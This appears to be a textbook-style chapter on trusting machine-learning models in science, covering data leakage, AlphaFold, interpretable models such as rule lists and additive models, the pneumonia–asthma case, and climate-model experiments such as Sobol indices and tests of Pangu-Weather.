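Most importantly, the bound applies only to new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a hospital tests the classifier on adults and then uses it on a population in which 10% of patients are children. The test provides no information about children. In the worst case, the classifier is wrong about 1% of adults and every child, so its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

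A model can fail badly on cases from a different source. In an example from cosmology, Doboszewski and Elder report that researchers trained a network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy. It was accurate to about 10% on galaxies from the same set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, but failed on galaxies from another set, SIMBA. A network trained on SIMBA also failed on IllustrisTNG. Testing on more galaxies from the original simulations would not have revealed the problem.

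Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that test results alone cannot justify trust in deep networks. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently in use, and their opacity makes it hard to tell which will generalise. Real-world data may also contain extreme events too varied for any test set to cover. Duede doesn't think scientists should distrust all deep networks, but he thinks trust in them needs a different basis from trust in a thermometer or a human expert, where people have other grounds for judging the process behind the answer.

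### Data leakage

A test score can also overstate a model's accuracy on familiar cases. One cause is data leakage, in which a model benefits, during training or testing, from information it would not have in real use. Suppose 40% of the scans in a test set also appear in the training set. A network that has memorised those scans and gets 75% of new ones right will score 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75%, or 85%.

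Leakage can be much harder to spot than duplicated scans. A researcher may fill in missing values using the training and test data together, so that the training data contain information from the test cases. A model may predict high blood pressure from a list of medicines that includes drugs used to treat it. Or a team may train a forecasting model on later years and test it on earlier ones, which gives the model information it would not have when making a real forecast.

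In their 2023 article *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of such errors and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By 2024 their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures do not show what share of papers have the problem, because they cover only errors that someone looked for and reported.

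Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the leakage errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage. Leakage had created the apparent trade-off between accuracy and a model that political scientists could read.

### AlphaFold as a trusted predictor

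AlphaFold 2 has a much stronger record. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold 2 predicts where the protein's atoms will be from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had already determined.

Part of the evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy comes from a contest held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures before the experimental results are public. This makes it very hard for the answers to leak into the training data. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next-best method's typical error was nearly three times as large.

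The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its predicted surroundings would match an experimental structure. Biologists usually treat scores above 90 as very reliable. Scores below 50 suggest that the prediction is unreliable, often because that stretch of the chain has no fixed shape. Since the scores vary along the chain, a biologist can rely on one region and ignore another, which an average error rate would not allow. A separate score estimates how well the program has placed different parts of the protein relative to each other.

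A model's confidence scores are also predictions, so scientists have to check them against experiments. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with maps from X-ray crystallography. Many predictions matched the maps closely, but some parts disagreed with them despite very high confidence scores. Terwilliger's team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

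Beisbart considers it fair to say that AlphaFold 2's record justifies believing its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation. That belief is reasonable for a protein that resembles those in the tests and has high scores. It is less reasonable for an artificially designed protein with few natural relatives, or for one that changes shape when it binds to a drug.

Even a perfect prediction of a protein's final shape would not show how the chain folds into it. A biologist who wants to know which part folds first, how long folding takes or why a mutation makes the chain misfold needs other evidence. Beisbart raises the possibility that AlphaFold 2 could provide some understanding of folding. To gain that understanding, biologists would have to find out what the network uses to make its predictions. Its accuracy does not show whether it has learned something about the forces between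 atoms or depends mainly on patterns among related sequences.

### When the output is only a suggestion

Opacity matters less if scientists do not ask anyone to believe the output. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction between discovery, how scientists arrive at an idea, and justification, how they show that it is correct. A network can help with discovery even if nobody understands how it produced its output, as long as scientists justify the idea by other means.

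His clearest case is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that they calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This convinced them that there was a relationship to find. They identified the measurements that contributed most and combined them into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope. Their first conjecture failed on knots that they had constructed to test it, so they revised it and proved the following theorem:

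|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a constant, vol(K) is the volume of the curved space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets. The proof does not use the network, so a fault in the network could not undermine it. But a proof that people have checked may not give them understanding.

One could object that the mathematicians opened the black box slightly, since they used an explanation method to find the important measurements. Duede replies that people could see the network's inputs anyway, and that the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. He is right that the proof doesn't need the explanation. But the explanation made the discovery easier, so there can be good reasons to investigate a network even when no published result depends on its reliability.

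Duede's other case is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then looked for known physical quantities that varied from place to place in the same way as the network's predictions. They found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation. Duede argues that a theory built on these measures has to succeed by the normal standards of geophysics, whatever the network did.

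In 2019, however, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using logistic regression with only two adjustable parameters. The deep network was therefore unnecessary for the accuracy that had impressed people. This does not refute Duede, because geophysicists can still test the stress measures independently. But even when a model only provides ideas, it is worth trying a simple alternative first.

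Duede uses protein-structure prediction as an example of the opposite situation, in which scientists treat the outputs as findings. He thinks opacity is a problem there because people cannot examine the reasoning behind a prediction. This seems to conflict with Beisbart's view of AlphaFold, but biologists can use the same prediction either as a starting point or as a finding. Someone who uses a predicted shape to begin interpreting X-ray data can let the data justify the final structure. Someone who designs a drug from the prediction without any experiment depends on AlphaFold being right.

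Whether a black box is enough also depends on how long its suggestions take to check. A mathematician can test a conjecture on thousands of knots in an afternoon, while a clinical trial may take years. A model whose suggestions are usually wrong could therefore be a great help to the mathematician but useless to a doctor.

### Checking a black box from outside

Black-hole astronomers have a practical reason to want faster methods, even opaque ones. The Event Horizon Telescope collects data faster than its team can analyse them, and the image of the black hole in M87 from the 2018 observations did not appear until 2024. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for using an opaque method:

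- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should track any bias that their choices may introduce.
- They should test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- Beyond that domain, they should trust its results only where independent methods agree.

If astronomers meet the conditions on training data, bias and testing, Doboszewski and Elder would let them use a black box to monitor known sources at familiar resolutions, and see little need to explain the method. For sharper images or new physical conditions, they also require independent agreement.

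This can be hard to get. A method called PRIMO, for example, learned patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and used them to fill gaps in the 2017 data on M87, producing an image about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no other method can check them. They also point out that PRIMO's developers chose the black hole's mass for the simulations based partly on the original analysis of the same data, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems. Simulations of Sagittarius A\* have failed observational tests, so training on them could also pass their faults on to the image.

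Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method wrongly reports a bright spot in 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of images. But if a shared assumption causes all the errors, both will be wrong in the same 10%, and checking with the second method won't reveal any of the first one's errors.

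### When scientists need to look inside

As an alternative to transparency, Humphreys proposed that scientists improve their models by trial and error and treat the connection between a model and its results as a black box. Creel agrees that a record of success is important but argues that it is not enough for explanation or for detecting artefacts.

Her argument about explanation starts from mechanisms. On some leading accounts, scientists explain a phenomenon by identifying its parts and how they act on one another. Inputs and outputs alone do not reveal either. Someone who knows only that a drug lowers blood pressure cannot say how it works, however often the result recurs.

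An artefact, in Creel's sense, is a malfunction that produces something the designers did not expect or want. Scientists often can't verify a computed result except by more computing, so they need to examine how the program produced it. Doboszewski and Elder's conditions partly address this problem, since comparing a result with those of other methods can show that something has gone wrong, though not always what. When two cosmology programs disagree, researchers still have to find the faulty line of code. Doboszewski and Elder accept that if the asteroid classifier had made too many errors, its opacity might have prevented researchers from finding the cause.

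In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) argues that the harm done by opacity depends on the goal. He says scientists have epistemic control over a tool to the extent that they can check its results against the standards of their field and trace how it produced them. He thinks Humphreys's warning that machine learning could push people away from the centre of science is overstated, partly because people still choose the data and decide, for example, whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

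Ratti's main example is cancer genomics. Biologists who want to explain a cancer need to know how genes, proteins and other components interact to produce it. Networks tend to predict better when they have more inputs, but this also makes it harder to match their internal relationships to a biological mechanism. Ratti considers the match impossible for the best-performing models. To sort tumours into molecular types, however, biologists can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. The same network can therefore give them enough control to classify tumours but too little to explain a cancer.

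Ratti also warns that the choice of tool can change a laboratory's research goals. Molecular biologists have traditionally valued mechanisms, but a laboratory with a powerful classifier may begin to favour questions that can be answered with one. A biologist who still wants the mechanism may do better with a model she can interpret, if it predicts well enough.

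## Choosing a model that people can read from the start

The best-known argument for choosing a readable model, instead of explaining a black box afterwards, comes from Cynthia Rudin.

Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. So an explanation that people keep alongside a black box must be wrong about it somewhere. One that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users generally can't tell which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because people can see the calculation that produces its predictions. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should use a readable model wherever one predicts as well as the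 black box.

An explanation can also match a model's answers while misdescribing its calculation. Søgaard's rule for boxes and cylinders gives the same four answers as his toy network, but it uses neither of the network's intermediate numbers. The rule can replace the network without harm, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the network. Rudin objected to ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS for this reason. Age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not.

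### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
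4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. A 22-year-old with one prior offence reaches the last line, so the model predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

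Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter each piece wrongly 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one mistake.

A scoring system gives points for a few characteristics and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM can instead learn the points bⱼ from data by minimising

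(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is characteristic j of person i, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first part penalises wrong predictions, most heavily when the model is confident. Each bⱼ must be a whole number from −10 to 10, which makes the problem hard to solve but the result easy to use. In a RiskSLIM model of rearrest within three years, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds one point, release at 40 or older subtracts one, and the other terms add points for prior arrests. The total gives the risk:

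risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Someone released at 30 with no prior arrests scores 0 and has a risk of 27%. The same person released at 45 would score −1 and have a risk of 12%.

Additive models are more flexible. They replace points with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log odds of an event with probability p, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, which people can read as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ is a function of two inputs that matter in combination, which people can read as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The training algorithm fits the single-input curves first, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few.

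*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A typical patient had a risk of about 10%, or a log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old added about 0.35 to the log odds, which raised the risk to 14% if everything else was average. A temperature above 41.5 °C added at least another 1, which raised the risk to 30% or more. A doctor can see how much each fact contributed and dispute any of the curves.

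### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One system in the project learned rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if doctors had used the rule to send asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that had kept them alive.

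Neural networks made the most accurate predictions in the project, but the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same misleading pattern about asthma. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the asthma effect by changing one weight.

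Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. It had 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the original project, and the team suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern. The graph for heart rate showed that the model did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

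One way to correct the asthma term is to delete it, which leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged because each term averages zero across the training patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes making this edit with a physician and calls it conservative, because the model should arguably give asthmatics an above-average risk. An expert could instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. The obvious candidate is a record of how quickly and aggressively doctors treated each patient.

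The data cannot settle which correction is best, because they contain little information about asthmatics who went without intensive care. The test score cannot settle it either. Patients in the test set received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so a safer model may score slightly worse. Deleting the asthma term may leave part of the problem in place, since related terms such as chronic lung disease can carry some of the same pattern. People could find the pattern easily in the model, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to understand it.

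### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that with structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning), there is often no significant difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes. Many researchers assume that a model must be less accurate to be readable, which she calls a myth. She notes that a well-known chart of this trade-off, from DARPA's Explainable AI programme, was not based on data.

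Caruana and colleagues report results that support her. They tested their method on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each method. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many simple models and are hard to read.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
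| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Rudin saw similar results when she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again. The most accurate final models were sparse, meaning that they used only a few inputs. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this advantage.

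There is also evidence on the other side. On another dataset from the pneumonia project, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. More recently, *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) reports that sparse models of childhood asthma in coastal Virginia predicted less well than neural networks. But the sparse models showed how pollutants and weather acted together, using a standard measure called the relative excess risk due to interaction:

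RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

RR₁₁ is the relative risk when two exposures both rise, and RR₁₀ and RR₀₁ are the relative risks when only one does. For sulphur dioxide and temperature, RERI was 0.18, so if each alone raised the risk by 10%, the two together would raise it by 38% instead of 20%. A simpler linear model had made sulphur dioxide look protective. The sparse models removed that odd result, perhaps partly because they included interactions.

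Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means very little. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network might compare the bird's head and throat with those of known sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from.

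In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) discusses a version of this method that Alina Jade Barnett, Rudin and others developed for breast scans. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have performed, so the study does not show how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the model readable. He also describes BagNets, networks that judge small patches of an image separately and add up the evidence. They came close to the best networks of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

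Prototype networks and BagNets still contain deep networks, and people cannot read how those networks turn pixels into features. Grote calls such hybrids moderately interpretable, and doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace a deep network that does extremely well on medical images. Such a replacement is also doubtful for sequences such as text and protein chains, where the strongest models, including AlphaFold 2, are large networks.

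### Why many models fit equally well

Rudin has an explanation for why accurate readable models might be common, and it does not assume that nature is simple. For any dataset, consider all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error L(f) is at most L(f\*) + ε, where f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error that people will accept. If the best model is wrong 15% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 16% of the time. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

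The set of similarly accurate models can be large because data are limited. With 1,000 independent test cases, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so it may be impossible to tell which of two models with similar accuracy is better. Rudin argues that if the set contains many models that make different predictions, at least one is probably simple enough to read. She cites the fact that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data as evidence that large sets are common.

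This makes a readable model likely but does not guarantee one. The argument should work best where luck or unmeasured causes strongly affect the outcome, as with deaths and arrests, because even the best model then makes many mistakes and others can easily match it. When a network performs a task almost perfectly, fewer other models can match it. This may partly explain why readable models do better on hospital records than on images.

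The same argument also makes it risky to treat a readable model as a description of nature. Suppose the levels of two pollutants, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every record. Then these three models make identical predictions of the harm y:

- y = 3x₁
- y = 3x₂
- y = 10x₁ − 7x₂

In the first model, one pollutant appears harmful; in the second, the other does; and in the third, x₂ appears to protect people. All three are easy to read, but a scientist cannot tell from the data which is right without adding measurements from places where the two pollutants' levels differ, or running an experiment.

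Rudin sees the variety of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. That is reasonable for a tool that only has to predict. A scientist looking for a mechanism has more reason to worry, because the model she chooses may reflect her expectations. She can fit several good models, or refit one on different samples of the data, and distrust any effect that doesn't appear consistently. Even a consistent effect can mislead. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

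### When simple models are hard to read

The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) agrees that readable models are valuable but argues that simplicity doesn't automatically make a model easy to understand. His paper *ML interpretability* examines how people grasp the function that a model computes. In a linear model, a one-unit change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every other point. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, readers can't learn how one branch behaves by studying another, so they have to start with the whole tree.

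Räz finds that models become harder to understand as they gain inputs, terms, interactions between inputs or more complicated curves. No single scale combines these kinds of complexity. A small decision tree can contain complex interactions and still be readable. If a tree can grow without limit, it can fit any finite dataset perfectly but be impossible to follow. Räz therefore thinks people should say what they can understand about a particular model instead of calling a whole family of models interpretable.

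The model that predicted returns to hospital had the same additive form as the pneumonia model, but it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that contributed most for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. These terms are exact parts of the model's calculation, whereas a post-hoc explanation may only approximate it, but nobody can check thousands of graphs for another asthma effect.

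Grote accepts the case for readable models in medicine on certain conditions. He thinks a model should work reliably in new hospitals and help doctors make better decisions, and he is willing to give up some accuracy for stability. He cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, many images were unusable because of poor lighting. This example supports testing models in new places more clearly than it supports making them readable, since a readable model can also fail on a dark photograph. Grote says researchers still have to show that readable models reduce errors in practice. He cites research in which people struggled to spot faults even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

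Grote also questions the line between readable models and post-hoc explanations. The network for breast scans has a component in its last layers that highlights regions of the image. Grote asks whether building such a component into the network, rather than placing it on top, affects faithfulness. It does if the prediction depends on the component, because the highlighted evidence is then part of the calculation. But the earlier layers remain opaque, so the network is only partly readable.

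### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Some researchers think requiring readable models is too strict. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares black boxes with human experts, who often make good decisions but describe their reasoning inaccurately afterwards. People trust these experts because of their results. Oh argues that scientists can likewise learn from imperfect explanations of a reliable model.

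His defence has two parts. The first, "mediated understanding", is the idea that scientists learn by combining a model's behaviour, an explanation method, knowledge of the subject and experiments. For example, an explanation might suggest that a model relies on a certain protein to diagnose a disease, and biologists could then test whether the protein is involved. The second, "bounded factivity", is the idea that an explanation can be useful if it is true within stated limits. Scientists already use simplified models they know are partly false, so an explanation need not match a black box perfectly.

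Oh defends only methods whose explanations capture meaningful patterns in the model's behaviour, and excludes those that do no better than assigning importance at random. He cites Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that many popular methods fail that test, although methods designed for a specific task can be reliable.

The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks, because a doctor's good record is a reason to trust her diagnoses but not her account of how she reached them. Similarly, a black box's accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions but not a separate explanation of them. Oh's argument works better for hypotheses because, as Duede points out, scientists can test them independently. This is compatible with most of what Rudin says, since she is mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models, where a wrong explanation can do direct harm.

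### How to choose

1. Decide who has to read the model and what they will do with it. A nurse may need a score she can add up in her head, while an epidemiologist may prefer curves.
2. Train a strong black box as a benchmark. Rudin considers this a legitimate use of black boxes even when the final model has to be readable.
3. Fit at least two kinds of readable model to the same data, and put as much effort into them as into the benchmark.
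4. Compare the models on new cases, preferably from a different hospital, site or instrument. If the difference is too small to measure reliably or to matter in use, choose a readable model.
5. If the black box is clearly better, study the cases that only it gets right. They may point to a missing pair of inputs, a better way to measure something or an error in the data. Fix what you can and repeat the comparison.
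6. Go through the readable model with someone who knows the subject, and investigate any surprising term before using it or publishing it as a finding. If there are too many terms to check, look for a smaller model.
7. If the black box is still much better and the task needs that accuracy, use it. Treat any post-hoc explanation as a hypothesis, and test it against the model before relying on it.

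## Running experiments on the model itself

A scientist who has to use a black-box model can still learn about it by experiment. She changes an input or part of the model, runs it again and compares the outputs. This is often easier than experimenting on nature. For example, a climate scientist can remove the clouds from a simulation and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in the real atmosphere, and she can repeat the run as often as her computer allows.

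### A hierarchy of climate models

Experiments on a complicated model are easier to interpret if simpler versions of it exist. The climate scientist Isaac Held (2005), in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, argued that his colleagues were building more realistic models without understanding how those models behaved. He wanted them to study a hierarchy of models that differ by one major source of complexity at a time. Held (2016), in *Simulation vs. understanding*, outlines one for the atmosphere:

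1. Simplified equations for large-scale winds
2. A dry atmosphere on a sphere
3. A moist atmosphere on a sphere, with a sub-model for convection (the rising of warm, moist air)
4. A global model that can simulate convection directly if its grid is fine enough

Suppose the belt of westerly winds moves towards the poles when scientists warm the full model. If the belt also moves in the dry model, the shift does not require moisture. If it moves only in the moist model, they can look next at the role of moisture.

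Held compared this with biology, where researchers study bacteria, fruit flies and mice before people. Because of evolution, much of what they learn from a simple organism also applies to complex ones. They also concentrate on a few species, so their results accumulate. Climate scientists have to build their own simple cases and then persuade each other to use them. Held therefore wanted models to be no more elaborate than necessary, since other researchers are unlikely to adopt one full of somebody else's arbitrary choices. Lutsko (2018) complains in *Constructing a Model Hierarchy for the Tropics* that people who appeal to hierarchies often forget that the models in them should have lasting value.

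Held argued that this matters even to modellers who only want better forecasts, because they can test only some parts of a model in isolation. They can check the code for radiation under clear skies against very detailed calculations, but they have no comparable standard for convection and improve that part largely by tinkering. Many models, for instance, exaggerate a second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific. If modellers knew which feature of their convection schemes caused this, they would not have to guess what to change.

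One of Held's examples is a simplified moist atmosphere that Dargan Frierson and colleagues built. Water vapour in this model releases heat when it condenses but has no effect on radiation, so scientists can study the effects of the released heat separately. When the team tried three different convection schemes, the model produced three quite different patterns of tropical rain. In a full climate model, many other differences could have hidden the cause. A hierarchy of models therefore lets scientists partly get around the holism that Lenhard and Winsberg describe, but only if they check that a finding still holds as they add the complexity back.

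### Switching off one process

In a switch-off experiment, a scientist runs a model with and without a process and attributes the difference to that process. Astrophysicists could compare runs that differ only in cooling to test whether it would reduce the flicker in their simulations of Sagittarius A\*. Weather and turbulent gas are chaotic, so two runs will differ somewhat anyway, and the scientist needs long averages or many repeated runs to separate the effect from chance.

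A single switch can also mislead if processes interact. Water vapour and clouds, for example, both absorb infrared radiation from the ground, and some of what one absorbs the other would have caught. Suppose a model gives these results:

| Water vapour | Clouds | Heat trapped (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 100 |
| On | Off | 80 |
| Off | On | 40 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

Switching off the clouds in the full model reduces the trapped heat by 20 watts, but adding clouds to an atmosphere without vapour increases it by 40, so the contribution of clouds depends on whether vapour is present. The four runs together show an overlap of 20 watts (80 + 40 − 100), which a single comparison would have missed. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since ten processes would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs.

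Tuning is a further problem. A run without clouds still contains any adjustments modellers made elsewhere to offset errors in the clouds, so the result may not hold for another model.

### Sobol indices

Scientists know many inputs only roughly, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain, and may want to know how much each one contributes to the spread in the output. Sobol indices measure this for inputs that vary independently over chosen ranges.

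The method begins by splitting the model's function f into pieces:

f₀ = E[f]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here f₀ is the average output, and E[f | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. So fᵢ is the effect of xᵢ alone, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of xᵢ and xⱼ beyond their separate effects. Larger combinations have their own terms, and all the terms add up to f.

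Apart from f₀, every piece averages zero over each of its inputs. If two pieces are different, one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The pieces are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

Var(f) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + …

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f)

Sᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ / Var(f)

Vᵢ and Vᵢⱼ are the variances of fᵢ and fᵢⱼ, and each index S is a share of the total.

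For example, a model might compute f = 2a + b + 3ab, where a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each input has a variance of 1/3 and a mean of zero, so the average output is also zero. Averaging over b with a fixed leaves 2a, and averaging over a with b fixed leaves b. The remaining term, 3ab, is the interaction.

| Piece | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
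| 2a | 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 | 0.5 |
| b | 1/3 | 0.125 |
| 3ab | 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1 | 0.375 |
| Total | 8/3 | 1 |

A scientist who changed one input at a time, starting from a = b = 0, would find only the terms 2a and b. She would miss the interaction, which accounts for more than a third of the variance. Raising b raises the output when a is 1, where the function is 2 + 4b, but lowers it when a is −1, where the function is −2 − 2b.

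Analysts often also report a total index, which adds an input's own share to the shares of all its interactions. The total is 0.875 for a and 0.5 for b. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Analysts can safely fix an input at one value if its total index is close to zero, but not just because its own share is small. For example, b has a small share of its own but is involved in half the variance.

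Sobol indices depend on the chosen ranges. If b runs from −2 to 2 instead, its variance rises to 4/3 and the shares become 0.2 for a (down from 0.5), 0.2 for b and 0.6 for the interaction, even though the function has not changed. The variances also no longer simply add up if the inputs are correlated, as temperature and humidity usually are. The indices describe variation over the whole range, so they do not measure how much a and b contributed to one particular output.

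### Surrogates for slow code

For most real models, the averages can't be worked out by hand, but a computer can estimate their variance from pairs of runs that share a value of a but draw b afresh. The covariance between the paired outputs equals the variance of E[f | a], which is 4/3 in the example. A standard version of this procedure takes N × (d + 2) runs for d inputs and a sample size of N, so ten inputs and a sample size of 1,000 require 12,000 runs.

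Some simulations are far too slow to experiment on in this way. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, the meteorologists Selz and Craig (2023) ran a set of three-day global forecasts with ICON, a physics-based weather model. The set took 2,900 core hours (hours of work by one processor core) with a 20-kilometre grid and 1.3 million with a 2.5-kilometre grid.

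Scientists can instead fit a surrogate, a simpler and faster model that imitates the slow one. They run the slow model at perhaps a few hundred well-spaced settings and fit the surrogate to the results. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which interpolates between the known runs and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Scientists then check the surrogate against slow runs left out of the fitting, and use it for the thousands of runs that the indices require.

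The indices then describe the surrogate, and they apply to the original model only as far as the surrogate matches it. Sharp thresholds are a particular risk. If a simulated storm collapses below a certain strength and grows above it, a smooth surrogate may blur the boundary, and a few hundred check runs may include too few cases near it to reveal the error.

### Idealised tests of Pangu-Weather

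Learned weather models are also fast stand-ins, although their developers fit them mainly to records of past weather. One model, Pangu-Weather, used 16 core hours for a set of forecasts in Selz and Craig's comparison. It takes in the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure around the globe and predicts their values 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later, with a separate network for each interval. For longer forecasts, each output becomes the input for the next step. The developers trained the networks on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

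Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather had learned some of the laws of physics, although its training didn't require it to obey them. They disturbed the model's atmosphere in one place and watched how the effects spread. In a real atmosphere, such effects travel outwards at limited speeds. They expected Pangu-Weather to produce an immediate global response, because nothing in its training prevented one.

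They needed a calm background on which to see the disturbance, and chose the average weather for a season. But the network does not leave average weather unchanged, so they subtracted the change it would have made:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the network, x is the state of the atmosphere, x̄ is the seasonal average and f is an optional push applied at every step. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x stays at x̄. Any change must therefore come from the disturbance.

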